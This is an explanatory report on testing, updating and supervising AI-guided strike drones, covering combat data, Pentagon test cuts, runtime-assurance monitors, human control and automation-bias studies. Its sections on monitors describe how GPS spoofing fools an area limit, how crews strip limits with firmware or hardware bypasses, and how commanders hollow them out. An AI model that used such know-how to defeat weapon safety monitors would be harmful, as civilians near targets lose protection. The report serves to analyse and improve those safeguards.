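The team also turned down missions because of weather, technical problems or interference. Including those missions lowers its success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies that it declined between 43 and 115 missions for every 100 it flew. An army that counts only launches would miss the declined missions.

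Of every 100 sorties, 43 succeeded and about 47 failed because of jamming, interference from other drones or charges that did not explode. The remaining 10 or so failed for other reasons, including dead batteries, missed targets, and collisions with trees and power lines. Software causes at most a small share of failures in hand-flown drones. Guidance reduces losses to jamming but causes other failures, and nobody has published a comparable count of those.

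Public evidence of those failures consists mostly of single incidents, such as the drone that strayed in light rain, the Lancet that swerved into debris and the fatal crash in Zaporizhzhia. Schmidt and Guertin mention an American AI guidance system that failed under jamming and a drone that couldn't connect to a Navy ship. None of these accounts gives the number of successful flights, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. No one has shown that a particular test would have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

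A case in the Department of Defense's guidebook shows what extra checks can find. In 2023, specialists examined an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after it had passed the required airworthiness and safety reviews but before its test flight. They traced how people and software controlled the aircraft and asked what would happen if a command came too late, lasted too long or never arrived. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some concerned the handover between software and pilot, which is also where a strike drone is vulnerable when its link drops. The analysis needed no flights, so it can find some rare dangers before they occur.

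### What combat measures, and what it misses

Combat exposes software to conditions that test ranges can't easily reproduce, above all an opponent who is trying to make the drone fail. It also produces many flights quickly. If 50 crews each fly 20 guided missions a day, that makes 1,000 flights, and a fault that affects one launch in 20 should be obvious within a day.

The easiest thing to measure is whether a drone reached its target, but even that depends on video. If crews launch 100 drones and get usable video of the end of 60 flights, 54 of which are hits, the apparent success rate is 90 per cent. If half of the other 40 also hit, the true rate is 74 per cent, and if none did, it is 54 per cent. Flights without video probably hit less often than average, because jamming, bad weather and crashes all interrupt the video.

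A hit also doesn't mean that the strike achieved anything. A mortar or another drone had already hit most of the targets that Jajcay's team attacked, and less than 10 per cent of the team's missions were precision strikes that only an FPV drone could have carried out. The team's success rate measures how often its drones reached their targets, so a software developer couldn't use it to judge how useful the attacks were.

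Combat data is least reliable for measuring strikes on the wrong target. If the software mistakes a farm vehicle for a military one and hits it, the video shows a hit, and the record is nearly the same as for a correct strike. The crew may never find out what the vehicle was, especially if it was far behind Russian lines. People nearby may know, but they have no way to report it to the developer.

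Unless someone checks every impact, the trial-number calculation lacks its most important input, a reliable count of wrong strikes. With such checks, a thousand flights without a reported wrong strike would rule out an error rate above 0.3 per cent. If people discover only one wrong strike in ten, the same record rules out only rates above 3 per cent. The share discovered may be even lower for drones that search supply roads on their own.

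Combat use is therefore a good test of whether an update beats a jammer, but finding out whether it endangers civilians requires separate follow-up, such as a second drone that films the impact or an investigator who studies it later. People in the area also bear the risk of this testing without having agreed to it.

### Testing in the United States

The American military has faced the same problem with less urgency. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's first centre for military AI, says updates may have to arrive within hours or days, because AI that isn't updated in wartime becomes outdated and the enemy learns to corrupt it. He suggested that trained soldiers might test updates in their own units instead of sending them to a central facility, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. But he warned that a race with China could lead the military to field systems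 that fail in battle.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook says that nobody can test such systems exhaustively before deployment, and it recommends testing throughout the weapon's life. Developers start with parts of the software and simulations, then add real hardware, and keep monitoring the system after troops receive it. The guidebook is only advice, and it notes that current policy doesn't always support continuous testing and that contracts may not fund it.

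In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the independent office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. He said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of weapons scandals, including M16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam.

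The best evidence on the effect comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The test office's civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45, about half the original number, by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although GAO says that several factors contributed to this.

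According to GAO, the changes simplified some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO was also concerned about programmes that use a faster procurement route, which are becoming more common. By February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress who oppose the cuts, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The letter quotes GAO's concern that the armed services may use rapid prototyping to avoid operational tests, and says that the test office's annual reports had disappeared from its public website by the end of July.

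These cuts reduce independent scrutiny, but they don't prove that small drones are tested less, because the office concentrates on large programmes and the armed services and manufacturers do most of the testing. Hegseth said the cuts were meant to save money and speed up delivery in general, so they are weak evidence that countermeasures in Ukraine are leading the United States to test less.

Better testing could also make delivery faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes modern test methods as crucial to getting weapons to troops sooner, and found that the Pentagon's policies hadn't caught up with them. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. By August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to the letter to Hegseth.

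### Does constraint produce better weapons?

The defence analyst Branko Ruzic makes the most forceful case for speed in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), an article published by the US Army War College. He argues that sanctions and wartime pressure forced Russia to build cheap weapons, send them into battle early and improve them within weeks, while Western armies spend five to ten years on expensive systems that may be obsolete when they arrive. His main example is the Lancet, which costs $30,000 to $35,000 and, by Russia's own count, hits 77.7 per cent of the time.

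Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect, a programme's cost divided by its confirmed results. In his example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one costs a tenth as much. That figure assumes every munition hits. At the Russian hit rate, the munition's cost per target rises to about $38,600, and it remains cheaper than the Reaper until its hit rate falls below 10 per cent. Even a sceptic who thinks Russia has greatly exaggerated the Lancet's success would therefore have to accept much of his point about cost.

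But cost per effect, like the speed calculation, does not distinguish strikes on the wrong target from harmless misses. A munition that hits an ambulance adds $30,000 to the cost and nothing to the results, just like one that falls in a river. If a ministry paid manufacturers by results, as Ruzic proposes, they would have a strong incentive to improve the hit rate but little to look for wrong strikes, unless the contract also penalised those strikes. He accepts that the Russian approach has made weapons less reliable, that ethical oversight is minimal and that secrecy hides the failure rates, which anyone would need to judge whether the weapons are better overall.

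Ruzic's evidence also doesn't separate the effects of scarcity from those of war. Russia and Ukraine are short of money and parts, but they also face an enemy who exposes weaknesses within days. He says China can adopt the same habits despite its wealth, which suggests that quick feedback matters more than hardship. Critics of hasty fielding also want quick feedback. Schmidt and Guertin propose using front-line units to test small updates that developers can withdraw.

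The disagreement is over how much anyone should know about a weapon's software before its first use in combat. Ruzic accepts early failures as necessary for learning, although he wants ethical review boards that decide within 72 hours. Schmidt and Guertin reply that the enemy learns from those failures too, and that a hidden flaw may affect every weapon that shares the software. They want automatic checks after every change to the code, followed by a limited release. But withdrawing a bad version protects only weapons not yet launched, and it means going back to an older version that the enemy may already know how to jam.

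A limited release would avoid much of the delay that testing causes. Suppose that crews fly 1,000 guided missions a week, using a new version on a tenth of them and the old version on the rest. After three weeks, they have flown the new version 300 times, enough to support the 1 per cent claim if all went well. If the new software sends one drone in 100 to the wrong object, the trial produces about three wrong strikes, compared with 30 in a full release over the same period. The developers learn of these errors only if someone examines where each of the 300 drones came down.

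## Can fixed limits on board make up for less testing?

Fixed limits can make up for missing tests for some kinds of mistakes but not others. A simple device with a reliable clock and position data can stop a drone from attacking after a set time or outside a set area, whatever its targeting software does. But no simple device can check whether the software is right that a van in the camera picture carries ammunition.

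### A simple guard over complex software

Engineers call this method runtime assurance. It combines a complex function that nobody has fully tested, a trusted monitor that checks a stated limit, and a simple fallback. On a drone, the cycle would repeat many times a second:

1. The complex function, such as a neural network that steers, proposes the next command.
2. The monitor works out where that command would take the drone.
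3. If the drone could still stay within the limit afterwards, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, a switch blocks the command and the fallback takes over, for example by turning the drone back.
5. The complex function regains control once a set condition holds, or not at all.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs about 77 metres to stop. Its monitor must step in at least that far before the boundary, or about 130 metres before it if the drone's estimate of its position could be off by 50 metres.

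The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which switches from a complex controller to a simple one. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier and says its purpose was to control industrial processes that must not fail. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in engineering, credits it to a 2001 publication by Sha and traces its spread into flight control and spacecraft.

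In the original design, engineers prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 fighters from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

The aviation standard for this method, ASTM F3269, covers uncrewed aircraft and allows several fallbacks on one aircraft, for instance one to avoid the ground and another to stay out of a no-fly zone. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such limits can conflict, because an aircraft that climbs to avoid a hill may enter the no-fly zone. A strike drone could face a worse conflict if it reaches its time limit over a village, where a rule to explode at the limit would contradict a rule never to explode there.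 Someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

### The fighter that pulls itself up

The strongest evidence that the method works comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighters. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

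In Auto GCAS, the untested "complex function" is the human pilot. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. It always flies the same manoeuvre, so it is much easier to check than a system that computes a new escape each time.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated, so they may differ only because one is older. The laboratory, which helped to develop the system, says the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to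 Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

Its history matters for drones in two ways. First, a simple rule can take a long time to get right. Lockheed Martin describes nearly three decades of research, with flight tests of the final system starting in 2009 and service in 2014. But an army has to do that work only once for each kind of limit.

False alarms were the other difficulty. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used those flights to decide that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a crash became unavoidable. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and gave pilots an off switch.

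### What an unchanged monitor saves

If the monitor is separate from the complex software and stays the same, developers can update that software without proving again that the drone obeys the limit. Suppose a ministry wants good evidence that fewer than one flight in 100 attacks outside the permitted area. Without a monitor, that takes 299 clean test flights per version, as the last section showed, or 7,774 a year with a new version every two weeks. With a monitor, testers do the main testing once. They can also feed a small monitor program bad commands on a bench and examine every branch of its code, which they can't do with a neural network. After each update, they need only a short check that the monitor still receives its data and can still take over.

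A fixed limit can reduce testing only for the mistakes it covers. Suppose a targeting model would cause ten wrong strikes in 1,000 flights, four outside the permitted area and six inside it on the wrong object. A perfect area monitor would prevent the four outside the area, but the next version of the model could double the other six without triggering the monitor.

Hobbs and colleagues accept this, saying that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the main controller but can't replace that confidence. They also advise against using runtime assurance where a simple controller would do, because the extra parts cost money, can fail and give hackers more to attack.

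The monitor itself needs thorough checks, since a fault in it would affect every drone that carries a copy. *GURU* cites the same concern in nuclear power plants, where the usual defence is to install systems of different designs. Two monitors from different companies would be expensive to add to a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

Limits can also reduce the number of conditions that need testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the monitor's purpose as letting a learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety evidence hold. For a drone, that could mean confining it to tested conditions. If an army tests only six of the 24 combinations of weather, light and target type in the earlier example, it needs 1,794 clean flights instead of 7,176, and a monitor can withhold permission to attack in the other 18. This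 works for darkness, which a light sensor can measure, but less well for a cluttered background, which is hard to define as a number.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook presents runtime assurance mainly as a tool for testers. A predictable "wrapper" around the autonomous software can intervene and bring the system to a safe state, so testers can try risky behaviour without losing the aircraft. They can also use the same wrapper for any program that fits its interface. The department expects faster test cycles and an easier move to new missions. The guidebook also lists drawbacks, including extra computing, extra verification and the "significant challenge" of defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time.

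### Seven limits and what they depend on

A limit is only as reliable as the measurement behind it.

| Limit | What the monitor must sense | Can it trust the measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position | Not if it relies on satellite signals alone |
| Time | Minutes since launch | Yes, if the clock runs on board |
| Altitude | Height above the ground | Partly; air pressure doesn't show where the ground is |
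| Arming distance | Distance from the launch crew | Mostly, because the flight has only just begun |
| Target type | What the object is | Only for crude features such as size or speed |
| Number of attacks | Attacks already made | Yes for one drone; not for a group without a link |
| Expiry when the link is lost | Time since the last genuine message | Yes, because silence counts as a lost link |

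A time limit is the easiest to trust because an opponent can't jam a clock, although a clock that sets itself from satellite signals can be spoofed. The limit also restricts distance. A drone with a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour can't be more than about 17 kilometres from its launch point after ten minutes, unless the wind helps it. A circle of that radius still covers about 870 square kilometres and could contain many villages. Halving the time cuts the area to a quarter.

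To enforce an altitude limit, the monitor must know the drone's height above the ground. A pressure sensor gives height above sea level, so the monitor also needs a terrain map and the drone's position on it. An altitude limit can therefore have the same weakness as an area limit. It is most useful for interceptors, because a monitor that blocks attacks near the ground protects people and vehicles there even if the interceptor's recognition software fails.

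A minimum arming distance keeps the warhead from arming until the drone is well away from its crew. Armies have a strong reason to want this limit because it protects their own soldiers, but it does not protect people near the target.

A limit on the number of attacks matters for swarms and for bombers that return, but hardly for a one-way drone, which can attack only once. If ten drones share a limit of three attacks and lose contact with each other, none of them can count the attacks the others have made. Before launch, the commander can solve this by authorizing three particular drones to attack, but if a Russian gunner shoots one down before it attacks, the swarm loses that attack.

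A permission that expires fails in a safe direction, because a jammer can end it early but can't extend it without forging a message from the commander. The rule only has to cancel the permission to choose a new target, so terminal guidance would still work.

A strike drone also needs a different response to a broken sensor. Auto GCAS must not take over when a system it depends on has failed, because the pilot is still flying. A drone without a link has no pilot, so it must not attack when there is doubt. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the warhead unarmed until the monitor permits arming. If the monitor breaks, the warhead stays unarmed. The drone still falls somewhere with explosive on board, but it doesn't select a target.

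This caution makes attacks less effective. Suppose 50 of every 100 guided drones normally hit their targets, and a spoofer beside the target makes the monitors on 40 drones abort the attack. If those 40 would have hit as often as the rest, only 30 drones now hit. The defender can exploit the safety limit for protection, which gives the attacking commander a reason to switch it off.

### A false position passes the check

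Suppose a drone may attack only along a stretch of supply road, and a village lies six kilometres to the east. A spoofer makes the drone calculate a position six kilometres west of its true one, so when the drone steers for the road, it arrives over the village. If the monitor uses the same satellite receiver, it also places the drone inside the permitted area and allows the attack.

In this case, the monitor applied the right rule correctly, but to a false position. A thousand test flights without spoofing would never have revealed the problem, and writing the limit into separate hardware wouldn't help if that hardware read the same receiver.

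The monitor needs a second source of position data that the spoofer can't reach. It could require the position from map-matching to agree with the satellite position. It could also use what Hobbs and colleagues call reasonableness checks, which reject data outside a plausible range, such as a position that jumps several kilometres in a second. A spoofer that shifts the position gradually could pass that check. Map-matching is more robust, but it is complex software and struggles over snow or featureless fields. On a cheap drone without a second source, an area limit is useful against software faults but offers only weak protection against an enemy.

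### Why "not a civilian" can't be a simple limit

Area and time limits work because a weapon can check them by measuring its position and the time, but no measurement can establish whether a person is a civilian. That depends on what the person is doing and what the attacker knows about them. A farmer and a soldier may drive the same pickup, and a soldier who is surrendering looks much like one who isn't.

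Developers could use a second recognition model as the monitor, but it would be as complex as the software it checks and would need the same testing. A second model still helps if it makes different mistakes. In the earlier illustration, one model wrongly flagged 9.5 of 190 civilian vehicles, or 5 per cent. If a second model has the same error rate and its errors are independent, both models wrongly flag only about 0.5 of those vehicles. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both wrongly flag at least 4.75. Two models that learned from the same combat footage are likely to share many mistakes.

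A monitor can check simple features associated with some military targets. It could reject anything shorter than five metres, which would rule out people and most cars but not a bus. Like a narrower target list, such rules help little on a supply road, where the army uses ordinary trucks.

The best protection for civilians is therefore indirect. A commander can choose an area and time with few civilians, and the monitor can keep the drone within those limits. The monitor cannot detect whether a column of refugees has since entered the area.

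### Who may change the limits?

Russian units have already removed limits that got in their way, using the "1001" firmware to disable the manufacturer's flight limits on their Mavics. The manufacturer had designed those limits for civilian use, so it is no surprise that soldiers rejected them. But crews could also remove a limit meant to protect civilians if they thought it was reducing their hits.

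A commander can also weaken a limit without removing it. If crews keep having to request a larger search area, the easy solution is to set it at 20 by 20 kilometres every morning. The monitor still enforces the limit perfectly, but an area that large restricts almost nothing.

Digital signatures make changes to a drone's limits harder to hide. The limits are stored in a small file, and the drone won't fly unless an authorised officer has signed that file. An army could let crews tighten limits themselves but require a second signature from headquarters to widen them. After a wrong strike, investigators could see who had approved the area where it happened. But a signature doesn't ensure that the area was well chosen, and the organisation that wants the attack usually controls the signing keys.

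Separate hardware protects the limits from the software they restrict. If the monitor runs on its own chip, with its own clock and control over whether the warhead arms, a faulty update to the guidance computer can't alter it. But someone with a soldering iron may still be able to bypass the chip. Pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because it rarely interfered and they could turn it off. A drone limit that often blocks good attacks will give technicians a reason to bypass it.

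Cost is also an obstacle. A $50 monitor would raise the price of a $500 drone by a tenth, about as much as a cheap guidance module would. The guidance module justifies its price by increasing hits, which a monitor usually doesn't do. Armies may choose to buy limits that protect their own crews, but it would probably take a government rule to make them buy limits that mainly protect people near the target.

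### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) sets out the most elaborate plan for such a rule. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture covers AI systems in general, including weapons and software that makes contracts.

A planner would write a military drone's mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that a computer can apply. An officer would approve the plan with a digital signature. The rules would then go onto a dedicated chip in the drone, and the chip would check each manoeuvre against them, with or without a communications link. The rules could fix the area, the period and the types of target, and the drone's authority would end at those limits. If the link was restored and the drone received an order to stop, the chip would carry it out. Some kinds of attack could require separate approvals from,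 say, a commander and a legal officer.

The proposal would also treat an unauthorised change to the AI model as grounds for withdrawing the drone's authority, because the changed system would no longer be the one lawyers had reviewed. A unit that received a new model every two weeks would presumably need someone to authorise each version before its drones could attack.

Little of this exists yet. Blycha and colleagues report that one instance of the architecture is being tested in supercomputer simulations that compare the harm AI agents cause with and without it, but they have no results so far. A provisional patent application covers the enforcement chip. Their worked example is a fictional rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave the use of the architecture on autonomous weapons to a later paper.

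They call their statements that the architecture would prevent particular failures "design claims", which still need a formal specification and an explicit account of how an attacker might defeat the architecture. That account matters most in war, where an enemy will try to spoof the drone's position or capture the chip. They also warn that badly drafted rules can do more harm than good. The commander and the legal officer would still judge who is a lawful target and how much civilian harm is acceptable.

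Binding a signed order to the drone that carries it out would be useful even without the rest of the architecture, because it would give investigators a record of the limits that applied when the link was down. But the chip could enforce an area limit only as well as the drone knew its position, so the order would have the same weakness as a plain geographic fence.

### Limits on drones already in use

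Some drones in the war do fly with simple limits, such as the self-destruct timers, set search areas and chosen target types described earlier.

These accounts don't show whether a separate monitor enforces the limits or whether they are ordinary settings in the software that finds the targets. This matters because a faulty update could damage an ordinary setting along with the rest of the software. Manufacturers have military reasons to keep this secret, so their silence is only weak evidence that no separate monitor exists.

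Examining wreckage could show whether Russian drones have a monitor on its own chip, since it would be a physical part connected to the warhead. Beskrestnov said the separate circuit on the Molniya brought down in July 2026 was an anti-tampering device.

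## What remains of human control?

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses every target but often can't call off the attack in its last seconds. With area search, people choose the place, the time and the types of target, and their last decision may be the launch. Lawyers, soldiers and officials disagree about whether that is enough control. Frequent updates add another problem, because a weapon may fly with different software from the version people approved.

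### Five moments of control

People can control a strike drone at five moments, from the design of its software to the last seconds of its flight.

| Moment | What people decide | With terminal guidance | With area search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and updates | What the software recognises, and what the drone does without a link | Remains, but matters less, because the software follows whatever the pilot marks | Remains, and matters most |
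| Area, time and target types | Where, when and what the drone may attack | Remains, and the pilot can change the plan in flight | Remains, but nobody can adjust it without a link |
| Launch | Whether to send this drone now | Remains | Remains, often as the last human decision |
| Approval of the target | Whether to attack this object | Remains | Disappears |
| Stopping the attack | Whether something has changed | Remains until the link fails | Remains only if the drone has a link |

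In the Bumblebee attack near Borysivka, the crew had already agreed on the building, so losing the link only meant they could no longer stop the drone. In Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, people apparently chose the petrol station and launched the drones, but nobody approved the specific object to be hit or could call off the attack.

The two kinds of drone also differ in how much time passes between the last human judgement and the explosion. When a pilot locks on from 2,000 metres, it is little more than a minute. If a searching drone flies 50 kilometres to a road at 100 kilometres an hour and then looks for targets for 20 minutes, it is 50 minutes. By then a convoy may have left the road and a bus may have arrived.

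Human control doesn't guarantee a good decision. Ukrainian air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at military recruitment centres and at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. People chose those sites. A pilot might have steered round the building where one drone exploded, but attacking a city petrol station would have been no safer if a person had approved each tank as a target.

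People can also inspect the results afterwards. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that after the disputed "Terminator" trial of 2024, operators flew drones into the area to see what the ten autonomous ones had done. The developer says they found that the drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. He also told New Scientist that everything the drones found in the area would be dead, so by his account people exercised judgement only in choosing the area and hour. Inspection can improve the next launch, but if the drones had killed a farmer, it would have revealed the death too late to prevent it.

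### Are limits set before launch enough?

Armies have relied on such limits for decades. *Stop Saying "AI"* lists missiles that make the final choice of target themselves. The American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy home in on radars, and the American LRASM can pick one ship out of a group. No officer approves the specific radar a Shrike attacks. On this view, humans exercise their judgement when they decide to fire that weapon into that area at that time.

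In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates on autonomous weapons, assumes that people micromanage machines. Their alternative borrows from mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. By this reasoning, a commander needn't approve each drone attack, just as they don't approve each shot a platoon fires.

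A platoon leader who finds a village full of refugees can hold fire and radio for new orders. Hepworth and colleagues include monitoring the situation among the functions of mission command, but a commander can't monitor a drone that has no communications link.

The older missiles are also a weaker precedent than they look, because few civilian objects near a battlefield transmit like an air defence radar, whereas an army truck looks much like any other truck. Lundgren and Wood point out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon even covers landmines. Soldiers choose where to lay a mine, but it can still kill a child years after they have left. Limits set before launch can therefore be tight or almost worthless, as the earlier examples of a small area near a depot and a wide area with ordinary traffic showed.

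The Red Cross and human rights groups, which oppose AI weapons without a human in the loop, are among those who want a person to judge each target and when to strike it. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes judgement in war as weighing uncertainty, interpreting context and questioning assumptions. A person can do little of this for a particular truck that nobody has seen yet.

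A less familiar argument concerns restraint. The Israeli legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy forces but doesn't oblige them to attack every lawful target. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the means. The paper compares people who identify 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. The example concerns software that recommends targets to people, but the argument is stronger for a drone that searches for targets and attacks the first match, because no pilot can decide that a lone soldier limping away isn't worth a strike.

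Sceptics counter that human approval can be meaningless. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human-in-the-loop framework was "a nonsensical argument", because operators face constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. Soldiers also use many weapons without judging each target. For example, a gun crew that shells a map square sees none of the people in it. Some experts cited by Kramer even think weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it will hit.

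How much control people give up depends on which weapon a searching drone replaces. If it replaces shelling of the whole area, people give up little control, and the drone may harm fewer civilians. If it replaces a piloted drone, a person no longer looks at the target before the attack.

### Ukraine's argument from survival

Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and Russia already tests drones that choose targets without a pilot. Ukraine argues that a rule requiring human approval helps the attacker if only the defender follows it. Hoskins, despite his doubts about human oversight, accepts that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

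Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until the summer of 2026, calls autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" in Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* (2026) and says they will protect the countries that possess them. He adds that "the risks are not as high as you think", and his aides say the technology mostly identifies military equipment rather than soldiers.

Autonomy could also protect Ukrainian drone crews. In July 2025, Fedorov responded to reports that Russia had formed a unit, Rubicon, to hunt them. He said the goal was for an operator to control a battlefield drone from any city in Ukraine, with full autonomy as a later stage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*.

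The best argument for holding Ukraine to the limits is that they protect civilians, who are entitled to protection no matter which army started the war. Many of the civilians behind Russian lines are Ukrainian citizens, so a drone that searches a supply road in occupied territory endangers people Ukraine is fighting to free.

Fedorov's goal weakens the case for dropping human approval. An operator in a distant city is safe from Rubicon and can still choose the target, provided that the link reaches the front. Terminal guidance then takes over for the final seconds, when jamming is worst. The need to protect operators therefore justifies letting drones search an area on their own only for attacks that a remote pilot can't carry out, such as those on targets the pilot can't see before the link fails.

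Ukraine can argue that near the front, where few civilians remain, a strict approval rule prevents many successful strikes and protects few people. That is a good argument for a different rule there, but it doesn't apply to roads 100 kilometres further back.

Ukraine's defence ministry says a human makes the final decision. UNITED24 Media reports that current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how far those rules apply beyond interceptors. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

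### Do soldiers defer to the software?

Hoskins's objection rests on a testable claim. Psychologists use "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine too much and "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject its good advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people often changed their judgments in simulated decisions to kill when a robot disagreed with them. In one experiment, 135 people saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or ally symbols. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile. Their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to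 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In the task Holbrook and colleagues used, people had to rely on a fading memory, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. The researchers say they didn't intend the task to model real military targeting. It shows how people behave when they can't check the robot's advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

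In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and members of the public 9.0 per cent. Those rates include many rounds in which the advice was correct. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, about 8 per cent of cadets' answers and 18 per cent of the public's followed its advice, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. That probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519), so it seems to include cadets who were already right and kept their answer.

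The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed this gap, but that is an improvement only if the software is right, since people can also approve a bad strike because the explanation is convincing. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

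Together, these results suggest that Hoskins's claim is too strong. Other work with realistic tasks suggests the same. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* reports simulations in which people may have given the AI's information no weight. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is a review that found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that found none had all tested specialists on tasks from their own field.

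But nobody seems to have published such an experiment with drone crews in combat, where conditions may encourage them to defer to the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A Hornet pilot can quickly accept a box that the software has drawn around a truck, but rejecting it means searching again with less battery and a link that may fail.

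Fear of blame also encourages commanders to follow the software. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who wrongly overrules the software may look negligent, while one who follows it can claim to have used the most advanced tool.

Rejecting the software can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

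The experiments measure whether people accept a suggestion, but not whether software has already removed better options. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes a commander who sees several targets and picks the wrong one from a commander whose system has filtered out the alternatives. A pilot who looks only at marked vehicles could miss an unmarked ambulance behind them. A simple target lock, by contrast, offers no advice that the pilot could trust too much.

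### A version behind

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing tests. Giving weight to testing is sensible, but after an update "extensively tested" may describe only the previous version.

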